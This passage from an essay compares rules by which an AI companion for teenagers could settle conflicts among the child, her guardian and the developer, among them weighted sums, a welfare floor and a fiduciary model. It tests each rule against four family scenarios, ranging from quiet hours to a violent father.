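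The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes later work on truthful reporting and concludes that aligning AI with conflicting preferences is partly a problem of designing rules that account for strategic behaviour. One such study, *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), also defines a weaker standard, under which people can gain only a little by misreporting. The weighted sum fails even this standard in Case 1, where misreporting gets the girl an outcome she honestly rates 9 instead of one she rates 3.

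Real teenagers don't submit numbers, so a companion would have to infer how much the girl cares from what she writes. She would soon learn that "I'll literally die if I fail this" works better than "I'd like to practise a bit more". She would lose sleep, and Case 3 would become harder, because software meant to detect real danger would have to find it among messages the companion had encouraged her to exaggerate.

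*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats alignment as a negotiation among principals whose values may conflict. In Case 1, the negotiation could be as simple as a button that asks her father for half an hour. He can look at her, ask about the exam and say no, and he learns far more this way than he would from a rating. In Case 4, no safe negotiation is possible.

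### A division by subject

A developer could let each party decide certain matters instead of weighing everyone's views on everything. The guardian might decide hours and features, the child might decide what she asks about and whom she tells, and the developer might decide how to respond to emergencies. ChatGPT's parental controls already come fairly close to this.

The division gives the intended answers in Cases 1 and 2. The father decides when his daughter stops using the companion, and she decides who hears about her attraction to girls. She gains nothing by exaggerating her rating of the quiet hours, because that rating doesn't count. She should also decide more subjects as she grows up, since a 9-year-old is competent to decide fewer than an older child.

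A party may still use power over one subject to win a dispute about another. A father who can't block questions about contraception might set quiet hours from six in the evening so that his daughter has little time to ask them. Dividing power by subject works best when each party's wishes about one subject don't depend on what happens in the others, but in families they often do.

Somebody also has to classify each request, and some requests fit more than one category. A request for chemistry help at 10:40 concerns both hours and schoolwork. In Case 3, the girl might see self-harm as a matter of her own body and secrets, while her mother sees it as a matter of safety. In Case 4, "family matters" belong to the father as much as to the daughter. The developer would write these categories, so a rule that seems to limit its power gives it considerable influence over the hardest cases.

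More seriously, dividing subjects among the parties does not limit how badly each party may decide the subjects it controls. A violent father who controls the hours of use could block access while his daughter is trying to find a helpline.

### A welfare floor

A welfare floor rules out any action that would leave the minor's welfare below a set level, whoever requests it. The guardian then chooses among the remaining actions. The floor resembles the harm threshold for overruling parents, but it also applies to requests from the minor and the developer.

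Suppose somebody estimates how well the girl would fare under each action on a scale from 0 to 10, and sets the floor at 4. In Case 4, referring her to her father and notifying him both score 1, and private help scores 7, so only private help is allowed, whatever he prefers. In Case 1, enforcing quiet hours scores 6 and lifting them scores 5. Both are above the floor, so her father may enforce quiet hours. He may do so even if she rates enforcement 0, because the rule doesn't use her ratings.

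Her father alone decides above the floor, so she gains nothing by exaggerating her ratings. But this also means her wishes count only as evidence about her welfare, although some of her goals deserve weight because they are hers. This problem is most serious in Case 2. She might find it painful if her father learned that she might be attracted to girls, but if that didn't take her below 4, he would be entitled to read her conversations if he asked. A developer that uses a floor should therefore combine it with a limited division by subject, so that a few decisions stay with a teenager even when a parent's choice wouldn't do serious harm.

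A floor also conflicts with an idea behind Harsanyi's theorem, that a group should go along with what all its members want. Suppose the diabetic girl whose father trusts in prayer shares his faith, and both rate a companion that never mentions insulin 10. Even if the developer rated silence 0, the two of them would outweigh it in any weighted sum that gives the developer a weight of 0.2. A floor would still exclude silence, because the girl could die.

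The floor avoids the need to choose a weight, but the result then depends on who estimates welfare. In Case 4, the low score for referring the girl to her father assumes that he is violent. Suppose the referral would score 1 if he is and 8 if he isn't, and let *p* be the chance that he is. The expected score is 8 − 7*p*, which falls below the floor of 4 only when *p* is above 4 ÷ 7, or about 57%. A companion that gave her story a 50% chance of being true would therefore leave his ban in place and send her back to him.

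An average can obscure the risk of a bad outcome, so the floor should apply to that outcome directly. The developer could, for example, exclude any action with more than a 10% chance of taking the girl below the floor. That would exclude the referral long before the companion was sure about her father. It would still let the companion enforce most bedtimes, because losing half an hour of chemistry very rarely leads to disaster. Somebody would still have to estimate each action's chance of taking her below the floor.

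People also judge harm differently. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), parents and child psychology experts reviewed excerpts from real conversations between young people and AI companions, and disagreed most over social questions. Parents also worried about companions promoting values that conflicted with their family's beliefs about sexual identity, sexual behaviour and politics. A panel of worried parents might therefore place an explanation of contraception below the floor, while psychologists might place a refusal to explain it there. The developer's own staff might score a late-night conversation too highly because the company earns money from it.

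One way to limit this power is to turn the floor into a short list of published rules. A model can follow a ban on a kind of behaviour, like the hard rules in OpenAI's Model Spec, without predicting how a particular person's life will turn out. A list for companions could require them always to name a crisis service when a child is in danger, and forbid them to tell an accused parent what the child has said. Outsiders could check whether a companion follows such rules more easily than they could check its estimate of a child's welfare. The companion would still need some judgement for dangers that nobody foresaw when writing the list.

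A floor doesn't prevent lies about facts either. The girl in Case 1 could write that she will hurt herself if she can't study tonight, and if the companion believed her, enforcement would fall below the floor. The companion should treat the threat as it would treat Case 3, which could lead to an alert. If she made the threat only to get more time, she would not want an alert, so lying has a natural deterrent, as in Fickinger's follow-up paper. If she is telling the truth, the same response gives her the help she needs.

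### The four cases compared

The weighted sum also needs ratings for Cases 2 and 3. Suppose that in Case 2 the child, guardian and developer rate keeping the girl's confidence (9, 3, 5) and telling her parents (2, 9, 5). Suppose that in Case 3 they rate secrecy (9, 1, 4) and an alert (2, 10, 8). With the child's weight at 0.45, keeping her confidence wins Case 2 by 6.10 to 5.05, and the alert wins Case 3 by 6.00 to 5.20. Honest ratings therefore give the intended answer in all four cases.

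| Rule | Case 1: quiet hours | Case 2: contraception and orientation | Case 3: self-harm | Case 4: a parent who hits her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended answer | Enforce them | Explain, and tell nobody | Alert the parent | Help her privately |
| Fixed ranking: developer, guardian, minor | Right | Wrong if her parents block the topic or ask to be told | Right if the developer requires alerts | Wrong unless the developer adds an exception |
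| Weighted sum with *w* = 0.45 | Right, but she can reverse it by exaggerating | Right, but her parents can reverse it | Right, but she can reverse it | Right, but her father can reverse it |
| Division by subject | Right | Right | Right if self-harm counts as safety | Unclear, since family matters belong to both |
| Welfare floor, with the guardian deciding above it | Right | Right about explaining, if she needs to know; wrong if her parents ask to be told | Right | Right if whoever estimates her welfare takes her seriously |

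Under the weighted sum, a single party can overturn the right answer in every case. In Case 3, if the girl rates the alert 0, secrecy wins by 5.20 to 5.10 and her mother doesn't hear that she is in danger. In Case 4, her father only has to lower his rating of private help from 1 to 0 for refusal to win by 5.15 to 5.05. Different invented numbers would give wider margins, so the example doesn't show how often such reversals would happen. But a developer using a weighted sum couldn't tell which families were exaggerating.

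The fixed ranking and the floor both usually let the guardian decide in Cases 1 and 2, but they differ in Case 4. The ranking gives the right answer there only if the developer has thought of an exception for that kind of instruction, whereas the floor can also cover an instruction that nobody expected. The division by subject protects the girl best in Case 2, where the floor is weakest.

### The companion as a fiduciary

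All four rules treat the companion as a referee between three parties, but it could instead owe loyalty to one of them. If the fiduciary model applied to the companion as well as to parents, the companion would act for the child's benefit and be accountable to her guardian for how it did so. Similarly, when a parent pays for a child's lawyer, the lawyer's duty is still to the child.

A companion can be loyal to the girl without always obeying her. It could refuse to keep serious self-harm secret if telling her mother would protect her. But it couldn't pass on a confidence merely because her father was curious, or count the developer's revenue as a reason for anything. The weighted sum lets the father's curiosity and the developer's revenue both count, at least a little.

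*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) examines loyalty in AI agents that negotiate or make calls on someone's behalf. Such an agent has to protect its principal's private information and hold its position when the other person flatters it or invents an emergency, without becoming so defensive that it refuses its principal's requests. A companion needs the same skills when a father picks up his daughter's phone and demands to know what she has said about him. Unlike a salesman on a call, however, the father has authority over the girl, and the companion should normally respect it. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants that deal with people other than their user, leaves conflicts among several principals to future work.

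The father can hold the companion's developer accountable without reading his daughter's conversations. The developer should tell him which settings the companion obeys, what it will refuse to do for anyone, when he can expect an alert, and how often companions have overridden parents' settings across all families. These facts about the product don't reveal what his daughter typed. In Case 4, a report that the companion had overridden his restriction last night would show him that she had talked, so it should go to a trained reviewer instead.

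The fiduciary model can give the intended answer in all four cases. In Case 1 the companion might think half an hour of chemistry would be good for the girl, but her father is accountable for her sleep and has made an ordinary decision about it. A loyal companion can tell her that the limit is his and help her plan a quick revision session before breakfast. In Case 2 it keeps what she said private because nothing in it gives the companion a reason to disclose it. An alert would be in her interest in Case 3 but not in Case 4, so the companion sends one only in Case 3.

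However, the model may turn the developer into a third parent, because the developer decides what loyalty to this girl requires when it trains the companion. A company that has never met her would claim to act for her good, even against parents who may have known her for 15 years. When an American court appoints a guardian ad litem to represent a child's interests in a case, the court can supervise and remove that person. The developer has no such appointment, and it earns money when the girl keeps talking.

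A defender can reply that the developer has this influence under every rule, since it would write the ranking, choose the weights, draw the boundaries between subjects or set the floor. A duty of loyalty would at least restrict how it uses that influence. This is correct, but "her benefit" is so broad that a company convinced her father's church was bad for her could steer her away from it and claim to be acting loyally.

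The objection therefore counts against a general duty to promote the girl's welfare, but much less against narrower duties. The developer can promise that its companion won't deceive her, use her confidences against her, keep her talking for profit or help anyone push her below the floor. The developer doesn't need a view about her religion, career or bedtime to make these promises, and those are what a third parent would want to decide.

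Case 4 still requires the developer to act against a parent on the word of one girl. An innocent father would feel, with some reason, that a stranger had taken his daughter's side. But a teacher who heard the same story would also help her first and leave judging her father to people who can investigate, and hardly anyone would say the teacher was acting as a third parent.
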